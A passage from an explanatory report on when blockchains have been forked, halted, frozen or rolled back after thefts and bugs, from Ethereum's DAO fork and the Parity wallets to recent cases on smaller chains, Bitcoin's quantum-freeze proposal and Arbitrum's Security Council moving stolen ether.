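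The vote itself moved no money. Operators who installed the new version of Geth joined the fork unless they started the program with the "oppose-dao-fork" setting. Those who didn't update stayed on the old chain. The default therefore most affected operators who updated routinely and had no strong opinion about the fork.

Mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners, held their own votes. At one large pool, ethermine, 75% of the computing power that voted backed the fork. At another, ethpool, 65% voted against it, but the operator supported the fork anyway. Other major pools had already committed to it, and the operator did not want to risk its miners' income on a chain that others would probably abandon. Miners in a fork have a strong reason to join the side they expect to win, even if they disagree with it.

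### What changed at block 1,920,000

The fork took effect on 20 July. It made a single edit to the balances that every node keeps, whereas most hard forks change the rules for future blocks. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, formally describes the change. At the start of block 1,920,000, upgraded software moved all the ether from 116 listed accounts, including The DAO and its child DAOs, to a refund contract. Nobody had signed these transfers. Old software did not make the edit, so it rejected the new chain. For ten blocks, upgraded software also required miners to include the label "dao-hard-fork", which helped it tell the two chains apart.

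Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that the hard fork had moved about 12 million ether, nearly 15% of the supply. The thief had taken only 3.6 million of it, and most of the other 70% or so came from the friendly hackers' rescue. Even if the thief's share had stayed frozen permanently, the friendly hackers could have repaid 0.70 ether for each ether invested. The fork raised that to full repayment.

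Investors sent their DAO tokens to the refund contract and received one ether for every 100 tokens. The contract took the tokens before it paid out, which avoided the flaw that had allowed the theft. It returned about 4.5 million ether on the day of the fork. About 463,000 more went to a curator, who would handle cases the exchange rate did not cover.

The reversal didn't change anyone else's payments. People who had bought tokens between 17 June and 20 July kept them, and people who had been paid kept the money. Accounts of the episode often get this wrong. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021), for example, says Ethereum went back "to before the hack", which would have erased more than a month of everyone's activity.

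Secondary accounts also confuse two similar percentages. Buterin wrote that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain just after the fork. The 87% from Carbonvote describes how ether owners voted four days earlier, and it excludes the owners of nearly 95% of the supply, who did not vote. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* describes the other 15% of miners as people "involved in the decision process". *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) writes that 87.28% of "the token holders" voted for the fork, although that is the share of the ether that voted. The miners' figure is also only a snapshot, and on the same day Bitcoin Magazine's *Rejecting Today's Hard Fork, the Ethereum Classic Project Continues* put the share of computing power on the new chain at well over 90%.

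### Two chains and replayed payments

Ethereum Classic, the project that kept the old chain running, published its founding post five days before the fork. The project argued that a fork was legitimate only to correct bugs in the platform itself (Ethereum Classic, 2016). The DAO's bug was in a program that other people had built on Ethereum, and the platform had run it exactly as written. By this reasoning, the fork was a bailout of investors who had made a bad choice.

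As in any such split, owners of ether now had coins on both chains. Both chains still accepted the same signatures, which led to an expensive problem called a replay. If an exchange paid a customer 10 ether on the new chain, the customer could copy the signed payment and broadcast it on the old chain. The exchange would then also lose 10 classic coins it hadn't meant to send.

When Buterin announced the fork, he warned people who wanted to use the old chain to guard against replays, and said users with no interest in it had nothing to worry about. That advice would have been reasonable if the old chain had died within days, but exchanges soon had customers who wanted their classic coins. Ethereum Classic's "Declaration of Independence", published in August, accused the fork's developers of deliberately leaving out replay protection, and said exchanges and thousands of users had lost their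 coins as a result. Developers could have prevented replays by making each signature specify the chain it was for. Ethereum added a feature of this kind later in 2016.

Ethereum Classic still exists, but Sirer writes that its coins are worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum's. Although the split did little lasting damage to the larger chain, it gave later opponents of rescues an example of what a disputed fork could cause.

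### Did insiders decide?

According to the founding post of Ethereum Classic, "special interests" controlled the foundation and forced the fork through. The post also alleged that the fork's supporters had hidden the coin vote, in which 19% of votes were against the fork at the time. It cites a discussion thread titled "A vote that nobody knows about is not a vote".

There was a conflict of interest. The DAO's promoters had announced Buterin and other leading Ethereum developers as its "curators", who checked which accounts could receive its money. *The DAO*, a critical history by Gerard, gives references for this. The announcement does not show whether the curators had invested in the fund, or how much. But people who had lent their names to The DAO had a reason to want it repaired, and some of them had unusual influence over Ethereum's software and public opinion.

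Defenders of the fork replied that nobody had been forced to adopt it. After the fork, Buterin wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation was following the community's consensus, which it judged from the coin vote and the applications and services that had moved to the new chain. He said the foundation would concentrate its resources there but had never opposed people using the same code to run other chains. The software also included a setting that let operators refuse the fork.

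They could also point to a danger for Ethereum as a whole. Sirer recalls that the attacker controlled about 5% of all ether and that another 10% remained at risk. Ethereum already planned to switch to staking, and the stolen ether could then have given the thief a lasting say in the network's consensus. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* notes that anyone with 5% of the ether would have been extremely influential under staking.

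Both sides describe part of what happened. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) concludes that a relatively small group with technical and economic influence coordinated the fork, and that miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified it by adopting it. The events fit this account. A handful of people wrote the list of accounts, chose the deadline, decided how to hold the vote and set the default. But they needed many more people to install the software, and miners had shown three weeks earlier that they could drop a plan within hours.

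The new chain's later success is weaker evidence than it appears that people agreed with the reversal. The chain kept the Ethereum name and most of the developers, so anyone who just wanted a well-supported network had reason to follow it. Refusing was easy, but a person who refused alone would end up on a network with fewer users, less software and coins worth much less.

### The Parity wallets

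Ethereum faced a very different loss in November 2017. Parity Technologies, which Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood had helped start, offered multisignature wallets. These require several key holders to approve a payment. To save space, the wallets relied on one shared program, called a library, for some of their code.

Parity had deployed the library without claiming ownership of it. On 6 November a user called devops199 found that anyone could claim it, became its owner and deleted it, which left the wallets unable to send money. In a report quoted by the security company Sophos, Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, about 0.5% of the supply. Blockworks' *The Ethereum 'rollback' idea was a joke* values the ether at $180 million.

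Parity had received a warning. In August a user of the code-sharing site GitHub had recommended claiming the library, according to the law firm Proskauer, but the company treated this as an improvement that could wait for a regular update. The DAO's developers had also had notice of the danger and were slow to act.

The ether was still in the wallets, but nobody could withdraw it. Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could make the wallets work again. In April 2018 a developer at Parity proposed such a fork, EIP-999. It would have restored the library's code at its old address, corrected so that nobody could claim or delete it. This was a milder change than the DAO fork in that it moved no coins between accounts. There was also no thief and no deadline, as there had been with the DAO. Supporters added that it was clear who owned the money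 and that the cost of returning it was low.

Opponents mostly accepted that the repair would work but objected to the precedent. In the forum thread *EIP-999*, one participant compared such proposals to court cases, because each decision would shape what people asked for next. Many other users had lost ether through typing errors and faulty contracts, and some of them asked why Parity should come first. Others warned that if a small group could decide whose money came back, anyone who had lost hundreds of millions of dollars would have an enormous incentive to bribe it. Critics also said that a bailout would reward Parity for changing code that guarded a fortune without getting a formal outside audit.

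When ether is permanently locked, the rest becomes scarcer and so slightly more valuable. An opponent in the *EIP-999* thread argued that releasing the locked coins would therefore transfer value from current owners to Parity's users. The same person said the proposal would damage Ethereum's reputation and called it "a contentious fork". After 2016, everyone involved knew that such a fork could produce a second chain.

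EIP-867, an earlier proposal, would have created a standard procedure for recovering lost funds, and people objected that recoveries ought to be rare exceptions. EIP-999 asked for one exception, and people objected that everyone deserved the same chance. Its author complained that no form of rescue seemed acceptable. The complaint has some force, but many of the objectors were not the same people. Another participant divided people into those who would accept no recoveries, only a general procedure, only a single exception, or either. Neither proposal could win over enough of them.

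Ether owners held another coin vote, which the proposal's author did not endorse. The news site Bitcoinist reported 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 neutral. These figures count votes rather than the ether behind them, so they are not comparable with the 87% from 2016. The proposal lost even though owners of the locked wallets could vote with their frozen ether. A narrow win would probably not have been enough either, because Ethereum's developers generally prefer to make the same changes in all their programs to avoid a split, and about half the voters had shown that they might refuse this one. The developers never put the change into an upgrade, and the ether remains locked.

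### The theft from Bybit

The next big test of Ethereum's refusal to reverse thefts came on 21 February 2025, when thieves took 401,347 ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The ether was worth about $1.5 billion, far more than either earlier loss, but it was only about 0.3% of the supply. Bybit kept it in a multisignature wallet that needed at least three signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers altered what those signers saw on their screens.

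The attackers broke into Safe{Wallet}, the outside service Bybit used to approve payments, and replaced some of the code behind its web page with a version that targeted only certain Bybit wallets. When Bybit's employees approved a routine transfer, the page showed the destination they expected, but the transaction they signed handed the money to the thieves. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the receiving wallets to North Korean operatives. Ethereum's nodes correctly processed the transaction, which had enough valid signatures.

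After Bybit's $1.5bn loss, Arthur Hayes, a former head of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would push for a rollback. Hayes said he would support one because "we already voted no on immutability in 2016". DL News' *Bybit's $1.5bn loss rekindles Ethereum blockchain rollback chatter, critics say unlikely* took this as a joke, but the remark shows how the DAO fork had become an argument for intervening again. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, doubted that one person could make the decision and suggested that the community might vote. His team also sought advice from Buterin and the foundation on limiting the damage.

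Tim Beiko, an Ethereum core developer, called a rollback after the Bybit hack "technically intractable", Sherwood News reported. The 2016 theft was easier to reverse because the ether sat in a child DAO for weeks and developers could list every account that held it. Bybit's thieves controlled the stolen ether outright and could start spreading it through other accounts at once. The Bybit theft also exposed no flaw in Ethereum or in a shared contract that an upgrade could fix, because the thieves had deceived the signers through what appeared on their screens.

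Suppose one of the thieves sold 1,000 ether on an automated trading service, and Ana bought it. She used the ether as security for a loan and sent the borrowed money to another blockchain through a bridge, a service that locks coins on one chain and issues matching coins on another. A rollback to the day of the theft would cancel Ana's purchase and the loan on Ethereum. But the coins on the other blockchain would still exist, with nothing locked on Ethereum to back them. If Ana had also sold some ether for dollars through an exchange, those dollars would still be in a bank. Thousands of people who had never dealt with the thieves would suffer similar losses, because a rollback would erase everyone's transactions from the same period.

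An edit of selected balances, like the one in 2016, would avoid erasing all that history. Laura Shin, a cryptocurrency journalist quoted by DL News, explained that such an edit was possible because Ethereum keeps a balance for each account, and developers can write a rule that changes one balance directly. In Bitcoin, each payment draws on specific earlier payments, so cancelling one invalidates every later payment that depends on it. But Ethereum's developers would have to decide whose balance to reduce. Once Ana owned the 1,000 ether, taking it would punish an innocent buyer, and the thieves could have moved the rest again by the time developers had written and tested the change.

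Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency crime, similarly told Sherwood News that reversing transactions would disrupt lending services, bridges and applications built since 2016 and set a dangerous precedent.

Blockworks goes further, arguing that no serious person in the Ethereum community wanted a rollback and that Ethereum's inaction proves its immutability. The first claim is plausible, although Bybit's chief executive did not dismiss a vote. The second does not follow, because if developers had no workable way to recover the ether, their inaction is little evidence of whether they would have done so. The Parity case is much better evidence of restraint, because a repair was available and people still refused it. Blockworks also lists the theft of $620 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and losses of hundreds of millions from Multichain in 2023. Ethereum did not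 intervene in either case.

### When an override was possible

The DAO fork was feasible because people had time to prepare it and could limit its effects to The DAO. The thief had to wait before withdrawing, which gave people just under four weeks to discover that their first plan was dangerous and prepare a second one. That was barely enough, since the fork came six days after the thief could have started the withdrawal process. The fork changed only a known list of accounts, so it affected nobody outside The DAO.

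The Parity wallets met both conditions even better, so feasibility cannot explain why only one group got its money back. Blame doesn't explain much either, because in both cases a contract's developers had ignored a warning while Ethereum worked as designed. The clearest difference is the scale of the threat. The DAO fork moved nearly 15% of all ether and took a dangerous amount away from a thief, whereas the Parity coins posed no threat while they stayed locked. By the time they refused the Parity rescue, Ethereum's participants had also lived through a split and learned that one rescue would bring requests for more. Three cases are too few to say how much each factor mattered.

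| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity wallets, 2017 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 27 days before the thief could begin to withdraw | No deadline | Almost none |
| Were the funds isolated? | Yes, in 116 listed accounts | Yes, in 587 wallets that could not send money | Only briefly, since the thieves could move the ether at will |
| Share of all ether | About 4.4% stolen; nearly 15% moved by the fork | About 0.5% | About 0.3% |
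| Whose fault? | The DAO's authors, who left a known type of bug unfixed | Parity, which did not act on a warning; a user then deleted the library | Thieves who altered Safe{Wallet}'s web page, and signers who did not catch the change |
| Other systems that depended on the chain | Few; Ethereum was less than a year old | More, but the repair would have left them alone | Many, including lending services, exchanges and bridges to other blockchains |
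| Result | Hard fork returned the money; the chain split in two | Proposal failed; ether still locked | No reversal |

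## How often have other blockchains been halted, frozen or rolled back?

Ethereum's participants reversed one theft and then refused to reverse any more. On smaller blockchains, overrides are a fairly regular response to theft. Between 20 August and 2 November 2026, people halted or edited at least six smaller blockchains: MANTRA, Cronos, Liquid, Neutron, Cosmos Hub and Core. Bitcoin was also overridden in 2010 and 2013, when a few people could resolve the problem within a day. Nobody keeps a complete record of overrides, so the share of thefts that lead to one is unknown.

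### Bitcoin's two early rollbacks

On 15 August 2010, someone created about 184 billion bitcoin in a single payment, almost 9,000 times the 21 million that are ever supposed to exist. The largest amount Bitcoin's software could store was about 92.2 billion bitcoin, and the payment had two outputs, each just below that limit. When the software added them together, the total exceeded the limit and wrapped around to about −0.01 bitcoin, much as an old car's odometer rolls over to zero. The software then checked that the payment didn't give out more than the 0.5 bitcoin the sender had put in, and accepted it because −0.01 is less than 0.5.

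Jeff Garzik, a developer, noticed the strange block within a couple of hours and reported it on the main Bitcoin forum. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, had a corrected version of the software ready about five hours after the bad block appeared. The correction was a soft fork, since it only added a rule against impossibly large payments. Nakamoto also asked people to stop mining temporarily, because each block they added to the bad chain made it harder for the upgraded miners to overtake. The corrected chain overtook the bad chain the next day, about 50 blocks after the bad block, and nodes with the old software then switched to it automatically. Miners could put most of the ordinary payments from the abandoned blocks into new ones, but the miners of the abandoned blocks lost their rewards.

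The second case began by accident on 11 March 2013. Version 0.8 of Bitcoin's software used a new database, and a miner running it produced a block that touched more records than the old database could handle at once. Nodes on version 0.7 rejected the block and nodes on version 0.8 accepted it, so the blockchain split in two. About 60% of the computing power was on the 0.8 chain. Under Bitcoin's ordinary rules, that chain would have kept its lead, and nodes on version 0.7 would have stayed on the other chain until they were upgraded.

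Developers decided in an online chat to abandon the longer chain. Version 0.8 could follow either chain while version 0.7 could follow only its own, so if most of the computing power moved to the 0.7 chain, everyone would end up there without having to do anything. Two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush's pool, agreed to go back to version 0.7, which moved enough computing power to end the split after about six hours. Miners lost the rewards for 24 blocks, or 600 bitcoin, worth roughly $26,000 at the time, and one user spent about $10,000 twice.

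Both rollbacks repaired faults in Bitcoin's own software, which even Szabo accepts as a possible reason to fork, so they are weak precedents for rescuing victims of theft. But they show that a small group can discard confirmed Bitcoin history if its members control most of the computing power and agree with each other.

### Calling the validators one by one

In October 2022, an attacker exploited a bridge on BNB Chain, the blockchain launched by the exchange Binance, to take coins worth about $566 million. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* reports that 19 of the chain's 26 validators halted it before the attacker could move most of the money to other blockchains. This limited the loss to about $100 million. The validators installed an update and restarted the chain hours later.

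BNB Chain said it had contacted the validators one by one, across several time zones. No one could halt the chain alone, but one organisation knew every validator and how to contact them. Zak Cole, an engineer at the trading platform Slingshot Finance, told Blockworks that this was "kind of sketchy". He thought a halt should take a huge amount of coordination among validators whose identities, ideally, nobody knows. But on such a chain, the attacker would probably have kept most of the $566 million.

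Berachain, a smaller blockchain, halted on 3 November 2025. Thieves had exploited Balancer, a trading service whose code other projects had copied, and taken roughly $128 million across several blockchains. Berachain's built-in exchange ran one of the copies, which put about $12 million of its users' deposits at risk. According to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025), validators stopped the whole chain while the core team prepared a hard fork. A co-founder known as Smokey The Bera conceded that Berachain was less decentralised than Ethereum, but said halting was the responsible choice when users' money was in danger.

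Restarting Berachain took more cooperation than stopping it. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reported the next day that many validators had installed the new software, which stopped the drained tokens from leaving. The Berachain Foundation still kept the chain offline because some of the companies that connect wallets and applications to it had not upgraded. The operator of a trading bot held the money, claimed to be a friendly hacker and offered to sign transactions returning it. The chain restarted soon afterwards and the foundation got the money back.

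A freeze on the hacker's account on Sonic, another blockchain affected by the Balancer theft, failed. The security firm GoPlus, cited in Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*, found that the freeze covered only Sonic's own coin. The hacker moved about $3 million in other tokens out of the account.

### Sui's freeze and vote

On 22 May 2025, thieves took more than $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the blockchain Sui. They moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze the other $162 million the same day by refusing to process transactions from two accounts. On a voting chain like Sui, validators with slightly more than a third of the stake can block a payment this way.

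The freeze kept the money from the thieves but did not return it to anyone, because only the thieves' keys could sign for it. Cetus asked for a change to the software that would move the money without those keys. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* set out the rules of the vote that followed:

- Validators could vote yes, no or abstain from 27 May, for up to seven days, with votes weighted by stake.
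- The foundation's own stake did not count.
- Other coin holders could take part only by moving their stake to a validator whose vote they preferred.
- The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes votes outweighed the no votes.

Slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the seizure, but validators with 90.9% of it voted yes, and the vote ended early. The order of events is a greater weakness than the low threshold, because validators had already frozen the accounts and the vote decided only where the money would go.

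The change was narrow. It let one chosen address act as each of the thieves' accounts for a single transaction, which the developers specified in advance. Nobody could use it again on another account. The money went to a multisignature wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec, an auditing company, held two each, so any two of the three could move the money, but none could alone. The foundation planned to sign only if another signer could not.

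### Why Flow dropped its rollback

Flow, a blockchain known for digital collectibles, had a similar emergency on 27 December 2025. An attacker used a bug in its software to create counterfeit tokens and got about $3.9 million out through bridges to other blockchains. Validators halted the chain, and the Flow Foundation proposed restarting it from a point before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of activity.

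Bridge operators objected because a rollback on Flow could not undo anything on other blockchains, just as one on Ethereum after the Bybit theft could not have. Suppose Ben had used a bridge to move $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours. After a rollback, he would have the money on both chains, and the bridge would be $1,000 short. Anyone who had moved money from Ethereum to Flow would lose the tokens they had received on Flow, while their deposit would still be on Ethereum. They would have to ask the bridge to pay them again.

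The rollback would not have recovered the $3.9 million either, because the money had already left the network. It would have shifted losses to bridges and honest users. Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, complained that nobody had consulted his company and urged validators not to take part. Within days the foundation dropped the plan. Flow restarted with its history intact, locked the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens, and began destroying those tokens. Some early reports wrongly say that Flow carried out the rollback.

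### August to November 2026

Between 20 and 25 August 2026, attackers took about $5.72 million from six blockchains by exploiting a flaw in a software module that the chains shared, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos EVM vulnerability exploited across six networks, draining MANTRA, TAC and KiiChain* (2026). Cosmos Labs maintains the module, which lets a blockchain run programs written for Ethereum and is used by many smaller chains. Cosmos Labs advised the chains it contacted to ask their validators to halt. MANTRA, a chain for trading financial assets, restarted after about 30 hours, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos EVM security incident prompts multiple chains to halt* (2026). MANTRA said that users' balances were unchanged, although Whale Alert's later count showed that it had the largest loss of the six.

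This was a common mode failure of the kind Buterin described, except that it affected separate blockchains. The shared supplier also made a coordinated response possible, because one company could tell the operators of all the affected chains what was wrong and what to do.

Cronos went further on 30 August. An attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as security to borrow more than $75 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the chain. White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the attacker moved about $6 million to Ethereum before validators halted Cronos. The chain stayed offline for almost 24 hours. Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that validators discarded 11,000 blocks before the chain came back, erasing nearly two hours of everyone's transactions.

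Critics pointed out that Cronos had worked properly and that the fault was in someone else's program. Ethereum had also worked properly when The DAO was exploited, but the fork that followed didn't affect other people's payments. White attributes the ease of the Cronos halt to the chain's small set of validators, many of them controlled by Crypto.com, the exchange that launched it.

Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin between traders, stopped about a week later, after someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, without permission. The people who took the coins claimed in an attached message to be friendly hackers. White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* explains that the halt disabled the machines that connect Liquid to Bitcoin, which made it harder to cash out. Blockstream, the company that develops Liquid, also asked exchanges to pause deposits and withdrawals of LBTC,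 Liquid's version of bitcoin. Bitcoin's miners did not have to agree to the halt, because Liquid has its own operators.

Later in September, validators halted Cosmos Hub because stolen money had arrived there from another chain. An attacker had spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a nearly abandoned blockchain, and used them to take over two applications that held $9.5 million. White recounts in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that Neutron paused first and Cosmos Hub then halted for about 24 hours. Before restarting, the Hub's validators moved about 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's coin, from the attacker's account to a multisignature wallet controlled by a group of companies that run validators. The attacker got away with $1.8 million.

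On 31 October, thieves took 97 million CORE, the Core blockchain's coin, from a staking service called b14g. Two days later, a hard fork moved 68.1 million of them, about 70%, from three of the thieves' addresses to a recovery address. The fork was mechanically similar to the DAO fork, which had taken Ethereum 33 days. It did not create any coins or cancel any transactions, according to 品傳媒's *Core硬分叉追回6,815萬枚CORE b14g遭駭代幣約7成歸位、尚未發還* (2026), which also noted that nobody had explained what part Core's validators had played. By 16 November, b14g had opened a website for claims, according to EconoTimes' *b14g Opens Weekly Claims for 68.15 Million Core (CORE) Repayment Plan* (2026).

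Halting or editing a chain in response to theft was thus close to routine in these months, but it worked only partly because some of the money had often been moved to another blockchain before anyone acted.

### Bybit's survey of freezing powers

The exchange Bybit (2025) reported examining 166 blockchains to count how many could freeze funds. Bybit had lost $1.5 billion to thieves nine months earlier, so it had an interest in the answer. An AI tool searched each chain's code for features such as blacklists, and people then checked the results. They found that 16 chains, or about 10%, could already freeze funds. Another 19 could do so after fairly small changes, for a total of 35, or about 21%.

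Protos lists the 16 under three technical forms:

| Form | How it works | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist in the program | The published code names the blocked accounts, so adding one takes a new release | 5, including BNB Chain and VeChain |
| Blacklist in a settings file | Validators load a private list of accounts and refuse their transactions | 10, including Sui and Aptos |
| Blacklist in a smart contract | Nodes consult a list stored on the blockchain itself | 1, Huobi Eco Chain |

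VeChain called the survey "clickbait" and denied that its code contains a power to freeze. It said that after a $6.6 million theft in 2019, its community approved a one-time blocklist and validators rejected transactions from the listed address. The community also approved destroying 727 million VeChain tokens. VeChain mostly disputes who holds the power. It acknowledges that the software includes checks that make assets immovable once a vote switches them on, but says no single party can use them. Blocking those transactions was still a freeze under the definition used here.

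The survey also leaves out many chains that can override their records by other means. Berachain, Flow, Cronos and Core appear in neither of Bybit's groups as Protos lists them, yet each halted, locked accounts, rolled back or moved coins. Ethereum had no built-in blacklist in 2016 either. Armin Reiter of A31 Labs argued to Protos that any blockchain can add a freeze if its validators or miners accept it. The 10% is therefore better read as the share of chains with a tool ready to use. It does not measure how many could stop a thief if their operators wanted to, or how often they have.

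### The proposal to freeze old bitcoin

Bitcoin participants are now arguing about a freeze that could cover far more money than any of these cases. Each private key has a matching public key, which others use to check the owner's signatures. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could do it. A thief with such a machine could sign valid payments, and nodes could not distinguish them from the owner's.

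Bitcoin's earliest type of address is especially exposed because it publishes the public key, while many later types hide it until the owner spends the coins. These early addresses hold about 1.7 million bitcoin, according to ForkLog's *Radical Plan to Shield Bitcoin from Quantum Computers Sparks Outrage*. That is roughly 8% of all bitcoin, and about 1.1 million of it probably belongs to Nakamoto. Once Bitcoin has a safer type of address, living owners who still have their keys can move their coins to it, but nobody can move coins whose keys are lost.

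Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, propose a soft fork with a long timetable. It would start after Bitcoin adopts a type of signature that quantum computers cannot forge:

1. About three years after activation, nodes would reject payments to the old kinds of address. Owners could still move coins out of them.
2. About five years after activation, nodes would reject the old signatures altogether, which would freeze any coins still there.
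3. A separate proposal might later let some owners recover frozen coins by proving that they know their seed phrase, the list of words from which many wallets generate keys. This would not help with the oldest coins, because wallets did not use seed phrases at the time.

Supporters argue that a freeze would take nothing from owners who have already lost their coins, while a thief who sold 1.7 million bitcoin could wreck the price for everyone. Opponents reply that a freeze would also take money from people who broke no rule but failed to act in time. One critic quoted in Stacked Bitcoin's *Frozen or stolen* predicted an instant crash, because a freeze would show that Bitcoin's central promise was negotiable.

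Adam Back, the head of Blockstream, wants developers to offer safer signatures now but not to schedule a freeze. He argues that Bitcoin has managed emergency soft forks within hours when necessary. The 2010 repair supports his point about speed, but it was a much easier case because nobody could mistake 184 billion new coins for an honest payment. A quantum theft would look like an owner spending old savings, so participants might spend weeks arguing about whether an attack had begun. An emergency freeze would also catch careful owners who had not yet moved their coins, which the five-year warning is meant to prevent.

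The proposal is no closer to adoption than it was in February 2026, when it received its number, BIP-361. On 3 December, the day after US government agencies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant cryptography, nine prominent Bitcoin developers made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026), they promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. They knew of no concrete attack and did not mention a freeze. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) notes that the fate of coins left in old addresses is unresolved.

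BIP-361 was still a draft as of 5 December, according to *2011년 이전 비트코인 2,300개 이동…실현손실 7일 평균 28억 달러 사상 최대* (채, 2026). Since the developers' announcement, some early owners had already moved more than 2,300 bitcoin that had sat untouched since before 2011, many of them to addresses that hide the public key. These moves reduce the number of bitcoin that a freeze would affect.

### What makes an override easy

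| Case | Whose cooperation it took | Time until the first effective step |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | Nakamoto and most of a small group of miners | About 5 hours to a corrected version |
| Bitcoin, 2013 | A few developers and two mining pools | A few hours |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | 19 of 26 validators | Hours |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators with more than a third of the stake, for the freeze | Same day |
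| Berachain, 2025 | Validators to halt; also outside companies to restart | Same day |
| Ethereum, 2016 | Developers, most miners, exchanges and users | 33 days |

The fast overrides all happened on networks where somebody could reach enough block producers within a day. BNB Chain had a contact for each validator, and Crypto.com controlled many of the validators on Cronos. Bitcoin's developers and pool operators were in the same online chat in 2013. A network with many machines can still be overridden quickly if a few organisations run them or if their operators all take advice from one supplier.

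Responding to a theft is also much easier if the chain can stop. On many voting blockchains, a minority of validators can halt the chain, which keeps the stolen money in place while people decide what to do. Berachain and Cosmos Hub both used a halt this way. Bitcoin and Ethereum keep producing blocks, so their participants would have to prepare a change while the thief kept moving the money. Ethereum's participants were able to make a change in 2016 only because the stolen ether was locked.

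Links to other networks make a rollback more disruptive, because it can throw the accounts of every bridge and exchange out of balance. Flow's partners had enough influence to stop a rollback, but partners cannot always do so. Cronos rolled back even though $6 million had already crossed to Ethereum. A narrow edit like Core's avoids most of these problems, provided the thief has not yet spent the money.

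Participants' attitudes may matter as much as any of these factors. Bitcoin discarded blocks twice in its early years, although Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not do what Cronos did. A handful of large pools still assemble most of Bitcoin's blocks, so anyone seeking to intervene would have few people to contact. But miners can quickly leave a pool if they dislike what its operator is doing, and Reiter sees a strong consensus among Bitcoin's participants against freezing anyone's coins. The pool operators cooperated in 2013 because nearly everyone wanted to get back to a single chain, and no proposal to freeze bitcoin has had that much support.

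## Can the power to override a network be captured?

Many smaller networks have a standing group that can override them quickly. Anyone who wants the network's money, or control over what it does, can try to persuade, sue, threaten or replace the group's few members. On Steem, a social media blockchain, a buyer replaced the group within hours in March 2020. The members of Arbitrum's Security Council kept their seats and keys after taking about $71 million in ether from a thief in April 2026, but within two weeks a court order governed what could happen to the money.

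### What Arbitrum's council can do

Arbitrum One is a network built on top of Ethereum. It processes payments more cheaply than Ethereum does and posts records of them there. A contract on Ethereum holds the ether that people use on Arbitrum, and other contracts carry messages between the two networks. Whoever can change those contracts can change who owns what on Arbitrum.

Two groups have that power. The holders of ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, make up the Arbitrum DAO and can approve a change by vote. The process takes about seven weeks, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026): a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary poll, two weeks for the binding vote, and around 18 days before the change takes effect. The Security Council, which has 12 members elected by ARB holders, can make the same change immediately if nine members sign.

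The council exists mainly to fix bugs, which attackers could exploit during a seven-week wait. In October 2025 it fixed one about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, reported it, according to the forum notice *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). A fault in the voting contracts took nearly three days to fix in May 2026, according to a later notice with the same title.

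### How the council moved the ether

On 18 April 2026, attackers stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from Kelp DAO, a service that issues this token to people who stake ether through it. Kelp's bridge between blockchains relied on a single verifier, so the attackers only had to fool that one. They used much of the rsETH as collateral to borrow ether from the lending service Aave, leaving it with about $190 million in bad debt. Some of the ether ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

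The council did not have the private key to that account. The notice *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how it moved the ether anyway:

1. Members signed a transaction on Ethereum that replaced the code of Arbitrum's "inbox", a contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The inbox normally identifies the real sender of each message. The new code let the council name any account as the sender.
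2. The council sent a message in the name of the thief's account, ordering a payment of 30,766 ether to a new address.
3. The council put the original inbox code back. All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the altered inbox in between.
4. Arbitrum's nodes received the message and made the payment as if the thief had ordered it.

The operator that puts Arbitrum's transactions in order could have taken the smaller step of ignoring the thief's account, but the thief could then have submitted payments through Ethereum and forced them through after about a day. A lasting freeze would also have required a change to Arbitrum's rules.

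The council acted at 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 20 April, which was 3:26 a.m. on 21 April in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Reports differ on the date, and the council's own notice gives it as 21 April Eastern Time. This must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before the time in the notice.

### Speed and the lack of limits

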